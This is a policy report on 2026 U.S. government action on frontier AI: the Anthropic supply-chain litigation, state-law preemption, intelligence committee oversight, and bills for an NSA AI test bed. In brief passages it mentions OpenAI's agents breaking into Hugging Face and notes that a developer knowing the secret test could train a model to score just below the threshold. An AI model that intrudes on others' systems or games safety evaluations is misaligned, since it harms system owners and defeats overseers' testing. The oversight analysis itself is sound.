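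The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records both sides' reasons. Anthropic said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be catastrophic, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought a supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

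Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In the Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner Condemns Pentagon Pressure Campaign Targeting Anthropic*, Warner questioned whether careful analysis or politics was driving the decision and suggested that it might be a pretext for giving contracts to a preferred competitor.

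Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

#### The California ruling

The California case concerned Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress enacted after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems. The section lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The secretary must first consider less intrusive measures and notify the relevant committees of Congress. Hegseth's letters to the committees didn't describe any alternatives he had considered.

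Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation and the related directives in March. Her order still allowed the Pentagon to switch to another AI provider by lawful means (Lin 2026). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and decided to make the block permanent.

The government first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company couldn't access the model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update, and said it could no longer trust the company because of its hostility in the press. Lin found no reasonable basis for treating Anthropic as a saboteur. She also pointed out that Emil Michael of the Pentagon had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a contract.

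She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also concluded that Hegseth had no statutory power to order military contractors to cut all business ties with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's evidence, which the government didn't rebut, the measures could have reduced its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

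Anthropic lost its claim under *Youngstown* that Trump had no statutory or constitutional basis for telling every agency to stop using its technology. Lin found that the company's brief references to procurement law and Congress's spending power didn't show that he had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. The ruling is narrow, since a fuller argument might have fared better, but it fits the difference between directing agencies and directing companies. Trump had much more control over which software federal employees used than Truman had over private steel mills. Lin could still stop agencies from carrying out Trump's instruction because, in her view, they were helping him retaliate against a critic.

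#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld this designation two to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The law in this case, unlike the one in the California case, didn't require an adversary or a bad motive. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

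Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, she thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the sabotage and malicious functions mentioned alongside it. Otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

The majority can point out that "extract data" appears in the same list with no mention of malice. But Henderson is persuasive about the consequences. Almost every software company decides what its product will refuse to do, and many can change it through updates. If that is enough to create a supply chain risk, the main limit on the power is the defense secretary's judgment that excluding the company is necessary.

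The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Judge Lin saw retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because contract negotiations had failed, and noted that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for years while the company advocated for AI safety. The court also accepted that the need for speed justified acting before hearing Anthropic's objections.

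On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their defense work, but other agencies can still buy it.

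The D.C. Circuit's reading could indirectly help a president who wanted to make frontier model review compulsory. If a developer refused a government test, officials could say they couldn't rule out manipulation of the product, even though refusing a test isn't itself manipulation. That might justify excluding the developer from defense work, but it wouldn't let officials stop the developer from releasing its model to the public.

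### Whether executive action can override state AI laws

A president might also want to remove state rules on AI developers. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and an agency can do so by regulation if Congress has given it power over the subject, but an executive order alone generally can't.

In Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

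Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the objections of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group. Its president, Alan Butler, argues that Trump has no authority to eliminate state laws, and the group says the commission can't preempt them either. Butler is right that Trump can't repeal a state law by executive order. The group's claim about the commission is more debatable, because federal consumer protection law could override a state rule if a company couldn't obey both. But a policy statement mostly explains how an agency understands the law, and judges don't have to agree.

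Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced the law in May before any court ruled. The new version relies mainly on notices to consumers, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements. The administration may therefore be able to weaken state laws by suing and threatening to withhold funding, even if it never wins a ruling on preemption. Members of Congress are considering whether to settle the matter with preemption clauses in AI bills.

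### Executive orders and statutes compared

| | Executive order | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel developers | Only where the Constitution or an existing statute provides it | Congress can require testing directly, within constitutional limits |
| Penalties | Only those in existing law, including the loss of federal contracts | Congress can create new fines, crimes and restrictions on release |
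| New money | None; agencies must use funds that Congress has provided | Congress can authorize spending and appropriate the money |
| Judicial review | Companies can sue the agencies, but some laws, including the export control act, limit their claims | Companies can challenge the statute's constitutionality; Congress can decide how they may appeal agency decisions |
| Effect on state law | Generally none by itself; agencies may preempt state law if Congress has given them the power | Congress can preempt state law or preserve it |

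## How the intelligence committees monitor executive action on AI

Some of the government information that matters most to AI developers is secret, including the NSA's test for frontier models and the text of the Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic. Most members of Congress have no special right to see it. Members of the two intelligence committees have a stronger claim, because federal law requires agencies to tell the committees about intelligence activities. But Congress wrote that law with spying in mind, and testing a commercial AI model is only partly an intelligence activity.

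### Senate Resolution 400

In 1975 and 1976, a Senate investigation found that American intelligence agencies had spied on citizens and plotted to kill foreign leaders. The Senate then created the Intelligence Committee through Resolution 400. Kaiser (1978), in *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, gives the vote as 72 to 22.

The amended resolution, printed in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, reserves two seats each for members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees, split evenly between the parties. Party leaders fill the remaining seats, which give the majority its one-seat edge. The resolution allows at most 15 members, though the committee now has 17. The resolution reserves no seats for the Commerce Committee, which oversees CAISI, so the senators who know most about commercial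 AI may not be present when the NSA explains how it tests models.

The Senate committee's vice chairman has more power than the senior minority member of an ordinary committee. The minority leader chooses the vice chairman, who runs the committee when the chair is absent and controls at least 40 percent of the money for staff. That money matters because few people can help a senator with secret material. Committee employees need a security clearance and must swear in writing to protect what they read, so a senator can't ask an uncleared AI expert from a university to review the NSA's results.

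The committee can investigate any matter within its jurisdiction and can subpoena witnesses and documents. The vice chairman can sign a subpoena, but only after the committee has authorized it, which the majority can prevent.

The committee has jurisdiction over the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA and the "intelligence activities" of every other agency. Those activities include gathering information about foreign countries for national security purposes, supporting that work, and countering foreign spying. The committee also authorizes the NSA's budget.

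### The duty to keep the committees informed

Resolution 400 called on agencies to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", but only as the "sense of the Senate", an opinion that doesn't bind the executive branch. Congress later amended the National Security Act to make keeping both intelligence committees so informed a legal duty. The phrase comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence*.

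Section 3092 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the Director of National Intelligence and the head of every agency involved in intelligence activities to report current activities, significant planned activities and significant failures to the congressional intelligence committees. They must also give either committee any material it requests on intelligence activities, including the legal basis for an activity, according to the text on FindLaw. A separate section covers covert action and sometimes lets the president limit notice to eight congressional leaders.

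Agencies can withhold some information, because they must inform the committees only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting intelligence sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. However, Section 3091 bars them from refusing on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. An agency can therefore more easily defend using the "due regard" clause to brief fewer people or omit a source's name than to tell the committees nothing.

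A bigger weakness is that agencies control when the deadline for notifying the committees starts. They should generally give notice within 14 days of a final determination that a significant activity should be reported, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). If the NSA finished testing a model on 1 March but didn't decide until 1 April that the results were significant, its notice would be due on 15 April. If it never decided that they were significant, the 14-day period would never begin.

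### How information reaches the committees

The intelligence committees get most of their information about executive action on AI from closed briefings and written notices, which are almost always classified. The Senate committee can let a representative of the president attend its closed meetings. Members can press officials for details they would not give in public, but members usually can't share the answers with voters or most of their colleagues.

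The yearly intelligence authorization bill comes with a classified annex, which contains spending figures and instructions to the agencies. If a committee wanted the NSA to hire more AI model testers or report on each test, it could put the instruction there without revealing the program's size.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, give the committees information that an agency's leaders might not volunteer. Suppose an NSA employee discovered that colleagues were mishandling a company's unreleased model. The employee could complain to the intelligence community's inspector general, who would have 14 days to decide whether the complaint was a credible "urgent concern". If so, the Director of National Intelligence would have seven days to send it to both committees. This procedure excludes differences of opinion about policy, so an employee who merely thought 30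 days was too short for testing couldn't use it. A CAISI employee would normally go to the Commerce Department's inspector general instead.

The Senate committee also reviews nominees for civilian intelligence posts. If the nominee for NSA director is an active-duty officer, the Armed Services Committee considers the nomination first, and the Intelligence Committee then has up to 30 days to consider it. The director sets the threshold for frontier model review, so senators could ask at the hearing how strict that threshold would be. But they can't take back their votes if a nominee promises to consult the committee and then rarely does so after confirmation.

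### Who can read the classified test for AI models

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but agencies still expect them to have a reason to see a particular secret. A senator's chances of learning how the NSA decides that a model is covered, or whether the testers found anything dangerous in OpenAI's Astra, depend on which part of the executive branch holds the information.

#### The NSA's part

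The NSA's test is the most likely to fall under the duty to inform, though the agency could argue that it doesn't because testing an American company's product doesn't gather information about a foreign country. The committee could reply that the NSA tests models to learn what foreign hackers could do with them and how its own operators could use them, so the testing supports intelligence work. The committee could also demand information about the test as part of deciding what to fund, because the resolution gives it authority over the NSA's whole budget.

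The Senate Intelligence Committee has the better argument. It has voted three years in a row to have the NSA evaluate frontier models, as Warner pointed out in June, so it would be odd for the NSA to treat the subject as outside the committee's oversight. The committee's members and cleared staff should be able to read the test, the threshold and the results for Astra on request. The House Intelligence Committee could make the same request under the statute. The armed services committees have a separate claim because the NSA is part of the Defense Department.

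A senator on none of these committees would need help to see classified material. The Intelligence Committee can share it with another senator or committee, but must record in writing who received it, and recipients can discuss it only in a closed session of the Senate.

#### CAISI's part

CAISI isn't an intelligence agency, and its agreements with developers cover commercial products. The Senate Commerce Committee and the House science committee would normally receive its results if they asked for them. No equivalent of Section 3092 gives CAISI a general duty to keep these committees fully and currently informed, so they have to know enough to ask. If officials refuse, the committees can turn to public letters, subpoenas or the budget.

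Resolution 400 preserves any authority other Senate committees have to obtain the "product" of intelligence activities relevant to their work. The Commerce Committee could cite this provision to request the NSA's finished assessment of a model that CAISI had also tested. It would have a weaker claim to the classified test, because the test is a method for producing assessments.

#### The White House's part

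The committees would have the most trouble obtaining White House officials' emails about the framework and their early drafts of it. Advice to a president about regulating companies usually isn't an intelligence activity, and the president can claim executive privilege, a right to keep some internal advice confidential. In 1974 a federal appeals court refused to make President Richard Nixon give a Senate committee his White House tapes, because the committee hadn't shown that they were "demonstrably critical" to its work.

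The finished framework should be easier to get. An official has suggested that it is unclassified, and the NSA, which helped design it, presumably has a copy. The Intelligence Committee could request that copy without fighting over the White House's internal discussions.

### Publishing a secret over the president's objection

Resolution 400 lets the Senate release classified information that the president wants to keep secret. The procedure works like this:

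1. Any member of the Intelligence Committee can request a vote on releasing information. The committee must meet to vote within five days.
2. If the committee votes to release information that the executive branch wants kept secret, it notifies and consults the Senate's majority and minority leaders, then notifies the president.
3. The president has five days to object. He must do this personally and in writing, give his reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. If he doesn't, the committee can release the information.
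4. If he objects, the committee can vote to refer the question to the full Senate. The two leaders can also refer it together.
5. The chair reports the matter to the Senate, which takes it up in closed session on the fourth day it meets after that, or sooner if the leaders agree. Discussion must end by the ninth day. The senators then vote in public, without further debate and without revealing the information.

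The Senate can approve the release, forbid it or leave the decision to the committee. A simple majority should be enough, since the deadline leaves little room for a filibuster, and the president can't veto the Senate's decision because it isn't a bill. With 56 seats and a one-vote majority on the committee, Senate Democrats could in principle release information about frontier model review next year without any Republican votes.

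The intelligence committees would have good reasons not to release everything about the government's tests of AI models. A developer who knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services could learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA. But the committees could safely publish how many models the government had tested, how many had serious problems, and whether the companies fixed them.

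In practice the committee prefers to negotiate. When it wanted to publish its findings on the CIA's interrogation program in 2014, it sent them to the executive branch for declassification and spent months arguing over deletions. A senator who leaks classified information faces an investigation by the Ethics Committee, which can recommend censure, removal from the Intelligence Committee or expulsion from the Senate.

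### Jay Clayton's two jobs

Jay Clayton, a former corporate lawyer and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, became Director of National Intelligence on 3 August 2026, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* On 4 October, Trump put him in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), Trump wrote that the group would report to him and to his chief of staff, Wiles.

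Much of the Super Intelligence Force's work falls outside intelligence. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the group as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The White House hasn't released details, but Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* relays press accounts of a charter that covers banking, energy, transportation, agriculture and emergency services. The group will also consider standards for advanced models and whether AI labs should be legally required to report security breaches and hacking incidents to the government.

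Section 3092 covers intelligence activities, whoever carries them out, so Clayton's title doesn't automatically bring all this under the duty to inform. If he gave the group an NSA assessment of a Chinese model, the committees would have a right to know about the intelligence work behind it. They probably wouldn't have a right to any advice he gave Trump on how quickly a lab should have to report a breach, and Trump could claim executive privilege over that advice.

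The Senate committee can still ask Clayton about much more than he is required to report. Resolution 400 gives it jurisdiction over the director and his office, not just their intelligence activities, and the committee can issue subpoenas on any matter within that jurisdiction. Senators could ask how much time he spends on AI policy, whether intelligence staff work for the group, and who pays them. They have particular reason to ask about the group's dealings with consumer groups and religious organizations, which Trump included in its mission. An intelligence chief can meet such organizations as a policymaker, but the committee would want to know if his agencies were collecting information about them.

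KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) quotes Clayton calling super intelligence a "national security issue" in a September interview, in which he also rejected a pause in developing it. That statement makes it easier for the intelligence committees to claim oversight of his AI work, because he would struggle to argue that the work was purely a matter of domestic economics.

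Clayton's appointment may improve Congress's access. David Sacks, the previous AI czar, held the role without Senate confirmation. Clayton has to work with the intelligence committees on his agencies' budgets and legal powers, so he has more reason than Sacks did to answer their questions.

But senators couldn't question Jay Clayton about the AI job before he took it, because Trump announced the role after the Senate had confirmed him and it didn't require another vote. CBS News' *Senate committee advances Jay Clayton's nomination for intelligence chief over Democrats' opposition* reported that the committee held his confirmation hearing on 15 July and advanced his nomination despite Democrats' objections. Several influential Republican senators didn't know about the group beforehand, according to a Politico report relayed in UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force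 in US*. The lack of notice was probably lawful, since creating a policy group isn't an intelligence activity, but it shows that even the president's own party can't count on being told in advance.

### The committees' work on AI in 2025 and 2026

The Senate committee's best-known public session is its yearly hearing on threats to the United States. For the March 2025 hearing, the intelligence agencies submitted a written assessment that China aimed to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Senators spent much of the hearing, however, on senior officials' discussion of a military strike in a group chat on the messaging app Signal.

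Neither intelligence committee appears to have held a public hearing devoted to frontier model review since Trump signed the June order. The committees may have discussed it in closed briefings, which they often don't describe publicly, so their leaders' statements are the main public guide to their priorities.

When the Senate committee approved its authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 by 14 votes to 3, Tom Cotton, its Republican chairman, praised the bill for returning intelligence agencies to their "core mission" of collecting clandestine foreign intelligence, according to JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*. His statement didn't mention AI, but in May 2025 he introduced a bill to require location checks on advanced AI chips sold abroad, to make them harder to smuggle into China.

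Warner emphasized a different part of the same bill, which he said increased both support for and oversight of the intelligence agencies' use of AI, to avoid "creating unexpected vulnerabilities". During February's dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, he had argued that the intelligence committees had long worked across party lines for consistent standards on AI in national security, especially where AI could affect Americans' rights or lead to deaths, the Hampton Roads Messenger reported.

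Cotton's and Warner's positions are compatible, which helps explain the lopsided vote. Cotton can support rules for how intelligence agencies use AI without wanting the committee to supervise what AI companies sell. Warner is more interested in the companies, and his plan to test models before release would take the committee well beyond its usual work.

### What the committees can miss

AI companies don't have to report regularly to the intelligence committees. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, Section 3092 didn't require OpenAI to tell Congress. The committees could learn about such an attack from the NSA, but only if the NSA knew about it and treated it as part of its intelligence work.

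Warner's recent comments on network outages show how much monitoring depends on informal contacts. He had spoken to cyber experts at the NSA, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, all of which had suffered outages, according to WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026). He concluded that the likely cause was teams rushing to patch the hundreds of possible flaws AI agents were now finding, and he doubted that foreign attackers or rogue AI agents were responsible. He wants a law requiring companies to disclose AI-related risks, and said with rules in place "we would have warned people". His explanation is plausible, but the public has only his account of what the experts told him.

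Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the committees themselves. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticize nine private AI forums that Schumer organized in 2023. Technology executives had extraordinary access to senators, but the Senate released no comprehensive record of what they said. Those forums weren't about intelligence, so there was less reason to close them. The intelligence committees have to protect secrets, but an executive's economic predictions and arguments against regulation aren't secret. The committees could hear such testimony in public and save closed sessions for test results.

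Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has proposed a separate Senate committee to handle AI in one place. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, thinks taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. A new committee could examine the NSA's and CAISI's testing together, which no existing committee does easily. But Section 3092 applies only to the two intelligence committees, so unless Congress amended it, an AI committee would have to rely on the Intelligence Committee to share the NSA's results.

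Even on the intelligence committees, minority members depend heavily on the chair, who largely decides which hearings to hold and which inquiries to join. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained on 30 November because Chairman Rick Crawford had kept the committee out of interviews that week with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its general counsel (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Himes said the committee's regular intelligence briefings uniquely placed it to ask how Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China. He had seen the intelligence but couldn't use it to question the people involved. From January, Republicans who want to investigate will depend on the chair in the same way.

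## How intelligence authorization bills turn AI security proposals into law

The intelligence committees can question agencies, and they can also give them instructions through the authorization bill they write each year. Since 2024, the Senate committee has tried to use that bill to open a facility at the NSA for testing companies' AI models. Congress has written into law the NSA office that would run the facility, but it doesn't appear to have approved the facility itself.

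### The Warner–Tillis bill of 2024

In May 2024, Warner and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act. Warner describes it as a way to improve how the government tracks and handles AI security and safety incidents. The bill also proposed an Artificial Intelligence Security Center at the NSA with a "test bed", a computer system where researchers could try to break a model without putting anything else at risk.

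The bill never became law, but Warner was then chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. On 3 June 2024 the committee sent the full Senate its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), which included the center. The act would also have given the president 180 days to create ways for companies and researchers to alert the government to dangers, such as an AI model helping someone write malware or design a pathogen. Agencies could in turn have warned developers about foreign attacks on their systems.

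The NSA had already set up the center on its own in September 2023, and the center had published its first unclassified guidance, according to GeneOnline. The committee's bill would therefore have written an existing office into law and given it a new job.

### How a provision moves through Congress

The committee's leaders settle much of the authorization bill before anyone votes. The committee began its 20 May 2026 markup of the fiscal year 2027 bill with a joint draft by Cotton and Warner, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Members then added 22 amendments in a single voice vote, which leaves no record of who supported them, and held roll calls only on the remaining disputes.

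A provision can disappear at this stage because the leaders leave it out of their draft. In 2025, for example, the committee's bill would have stopped contractors from selling intelligence officers' location data. The 2026 draft omitted this rule. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, offered an amendment to restore it, which failed by nine votes to eight. Without his amendment, the public record would contain no vote on the change.

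#### The classified annex

The spending schedule in the classified annex has the same legal force as the public text, because the bill incorporates it by reference. Suppose the public bill ordered the NSA to open a test bed, but the schedule allowed only enough money for two employees. Outsiders would have no way of knowing that the program could barely operate.

The committee's rules let any senator read the annex, but changing it is harder. Wyden filed two amendments to the 2026 annex to address intelligence activities that concerned him. Cotton ruled that they had missed the committee's deadline. Wyden appealed, and the Republicans set the appeal aside by nine votes to eight. The record shows how each senator voted on the appeal, but the committee never voted on the amendments themselves.

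#### Negotiation and the defense bill

The full Senate is supposed to vote next, but The Lobby's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a page that tracks the bill's progress, lists no Senate vote on it. After the committee backed that bill 15–2, Cotton said he expected the Senate to approve it, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Panel OKs FY 2026 Intelligence Authorization Bill*. The Lobby's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) page shows that the previous year's bill also stopped after the committee.

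Both intelligence acts became law as part of the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than six decades, and few members want to vote against one, so it is a reliable way to enact measures that would struggle to get Senate floor time. The fiscal 2026 defense act also has AI rules of its own, including a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

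Before the intelligence act can join the defense bill, the House and Senate have to agree on its text, and their disagreements may have little to do with AI. In 2025 the House's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* proposed a new National Counterintelligence Center, while the Senate committee wanted to move the existing counterintelligence center into the FBI. Negotiators settling a dispute like that could easily trade away a small program at the NSA.

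The leaders of the armed services committees then assemble the final defense bill, usually in private. Other committees can object to provisions on their subjects, and the leaders often drop a contested provision to avoid delaying the whole bill. In December 2024, the leaders released their compromise as an amendment to the WILD Act, an unrelated wildlife bill. National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) reported that people had expected the defense bill to be the last chance to pass AI bills in that Congress, but that the negotiators left many of those bills out.

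The House and Senate then vote on the whole package. A senator who wanted a test bed at the NSA could protest its removal by voting against the entire defense bill, but that would also be a vote against military pay and hundreds of other measures. The roll call records only the votes on the package, so it doesn't show who removed the test bed.

Even a provision that becomes law may have little effect if appropriators decline to fund it or an agency fails to carry it out. The fiscal 2025 act, for example, required intelligence and defense officials to set up a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine. A year later, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence complained in its *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, which explains the fiscal 2026 compromise, that they still hadn't done so.

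Congress can pressure officials by withholding something they want. For example, the Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill would restrict some officials' travel until they met certain objectives, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026).

### What happened to the NSA test bed

*Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, preserves the committee's original proposal. The NSA would have had to open a test bed to academic and private researchers at a subsidized price. Researchers could have studied companies' proprietary models there if the companies agreed, and the NSA could have offered contracts to encourage companies to do so. The NSA could have limited what researchers published only to protect classified or proprietary information. It would also have had to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute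 (now CAISI).

Congress enacted a much smaller version in December 2024. The text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504* requires the NSA to have the center but gives it only two specific jobs: writing guidance on stopping attacks that manipulate AI systems or extract information about them, and promoting secure use of AI in national security systems and among defense contractors. The NSA can add other functions it considers appropriate, so it could still open a test bed.

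The committee tried again in 2025. Section 607 of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) would have given the center "additional functions and requirements". Section 704 of the committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which contains the test bed, has the same title as Section 607. The list of the center's functions that Section 704 amends is still worded exactly as Congress wrote it in 2024, which strongly suggests that the 2025 attempt failed.

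| Fiscal year | Committee's wording | Final wording | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Section 505: a "research test bed" giving outside researchers access to companies' models "with the consent of the vendors" | Section 6504: guidance, promotion of secure AI use and other functions the NSA chooses | The test bed, access to companies' models and coordination with the AI Safety Institute |
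| 2026 | Section 607: "Additional functions and requirements" for the center | Apparently no change to the center's functions under Section 6504 | The additional functions, probably including the test bed |
| 2027 | Section 704: a test bed that includes "pre-deployment testing", with the vendors' consent | None yet | Nothing yet |

In 2025, House members instead wanted the center to write an "AI security playbook" on protecting the most advanced AI systems from theft by foreign governments. Congress appears to have enacted a version of this in the fiscal 2026 law, as a requirement that the NSA publish security guidance. Guidance is easier to agree on than a test bed because the NSA can write it without access to any company's unreleased model.

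#### Warner's account

Warner said in June that all three bills directed the NSA to evaluate frontier models, which overstates what the 2024 text required. The committee wanted the NSA to provide a place where outside researchers could test models. The text didn't mention testing before release or require the NSA to test any models itself.

His description fits the 2026 bill better. The committee added "pre-deployment testing" to the old sentence about access to companies' models, leaving the garbled phrase "testing of to proprietary third-party models" in the bill. Outside researchers would still be the main users of the test bed, but the NSA would have to use the test results to advise developers on protecting their models from attack and on stopping foreign governments from using them for hacking, weapons design or surveillance. This advice would cover more dangers than the June order's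 cyber threshold does.

Warner also said that "Trump allies" had rebuffed the idea in 2024 and 2025. The test bed was left out of the final bill in 2024, and almost certainly in 2025, but who was responsible is hard to establish. When Congress settled the first bill in December 2024, Joe Biden was still president and Democrats controlled the Senate. Republicans controlled the House, so they could have insisted on removing the test bed, but they couldn't have passed the final text without Democratic votes in the Senate.

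They had a plausible reason to object. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's 2023 order on AI, and the committee's text relied on computing resources from that order and on the AI Safety Institute. But a subsidized test bed would also have cost money, and the NSA or another committee might have opposed it. By 2025 Republicans controlled both chambers, which makes Warner's explanation more likely for that year.

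Warner helped lead the committee in both years, so he was in a good position to know what happened. But he didn't name anyone in his statement, and there is no recorded vote to check it against. Republicans weren't united against the idea. All nine Republicans on the committee voted for the 2026 bill, 13 days before Trump signed his own order on voluntary testing.

### The Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill

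The committee approved the bill 14–3. Wyden and two other Democrats, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Jon Ossoff of Georgia, voted against it. Heinrich and Wyden wrote that they objected to certain classified activities, to the annex's support for them and to the lack of debate about them. Wyden also criticized the bill for ending Senate confirmation of several intelligence officials, including the CIA's general counsel, and for leaving out whistleblower protections.

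Ossoff gave no reasons in the committee's report, and none of the published objections concerns AI. The secret activities might involve AI, but the vote is not evidence that senators disagreed about the test bed.

#### Sharing intelligence with AI developers

Section 701 would create a three-year pilot program in which the NSA's center shares intelligence with AI developers about foreign attempts to steal, sabotage or misuse their systems. For example, the NSA could warn a company that a foreign lab was secretly sending its model large numbers of queries to copy its abilities. Developers could use the intelligence only to defend against such attempts.

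The program would be open only to developers that supply AI or related infrastructure to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. A company that loses its government contracts could therefore lose access to the warnings, even though foreign spies might still want to steal its models. This could affect Anthropic, because the Pentagon can currently keep the company out of its systems, but Anthropic could still qualify if an intelligence agency outside the Pentagon uses its models.

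The committee tried to limit political favoritism. The NSA couldn't exclude a developer because of the political views of the company or its employees, or choose participants in a way that gave one company an advantage over another. These rules partly address Warner's worry that officials would use partnerships to put partisan pressure on companies. But they apply only to the intelligence-sharing program, and the test bed has no similar protection.

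#### Intelligence assessments before AI exports

The bill would also require the Director of National Intelligence to assess the risks of exporting advanced AI technology. The assessment would go to the president and the intelligence committees at least 90 days before the Commerce Department granted an export license. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence says these technologies include the weights of American AI models (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), advanced chips, and the machines that make those chips.

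If a company wanted to sell chips to a data center abroad, intelligence agencies would examine how well the buyer's country enforced its export controls, whether the chips might reach China, and what the buyer would probably use them for. They would also suggest safeguards and ways to check that the buyer followed the license's conditions.

The committee was unaware of any process that guarantees an intelligence assessment before a major export of chips or model weights. It argued for one because the government can't easily recover them once they reach a rival. Congress already requires such assessments for some other sensitive exports.

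Neither the intelligence director nor Congress could veto a license under this proposal, but the 90-day wait would give members time to object publicly or pass a law. The proposal could also slow routine sales to allies if agencies had to write a separate report for every license, and it would add to the workload of analysts who watch for threats.

The committee put a similar instruction in its report, which also covers agreements on AI with foreign governments. Agencies usually take such instructions seriously because the committee influences their budgets, but a committee report isn't a statute. Without the bill, the intelligence director could still write assessments, but the Commerce Department would have no legal duty to wait for them.

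#### Rules for the intelligence agencies' own AI

Several other sections cover the agencies' own use of AI. Every six months, the Director of National Intelligence would have to send the committees a classified report on new uses that agencies were considering for the next year. Members could then ask about risks and testing before an agency committed to a system.

The NSA would also review whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process can identify vulnerabilities in AI systems. The government uses this process to decide whether to tell a company about a flaw in its software or keep the flaw secret for intelligence work. The review matters to developers because an agency that finds a weakness in a company's model must also choose whether to help fix it or exploit it.

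### The House committee's fiscal 2027 bill

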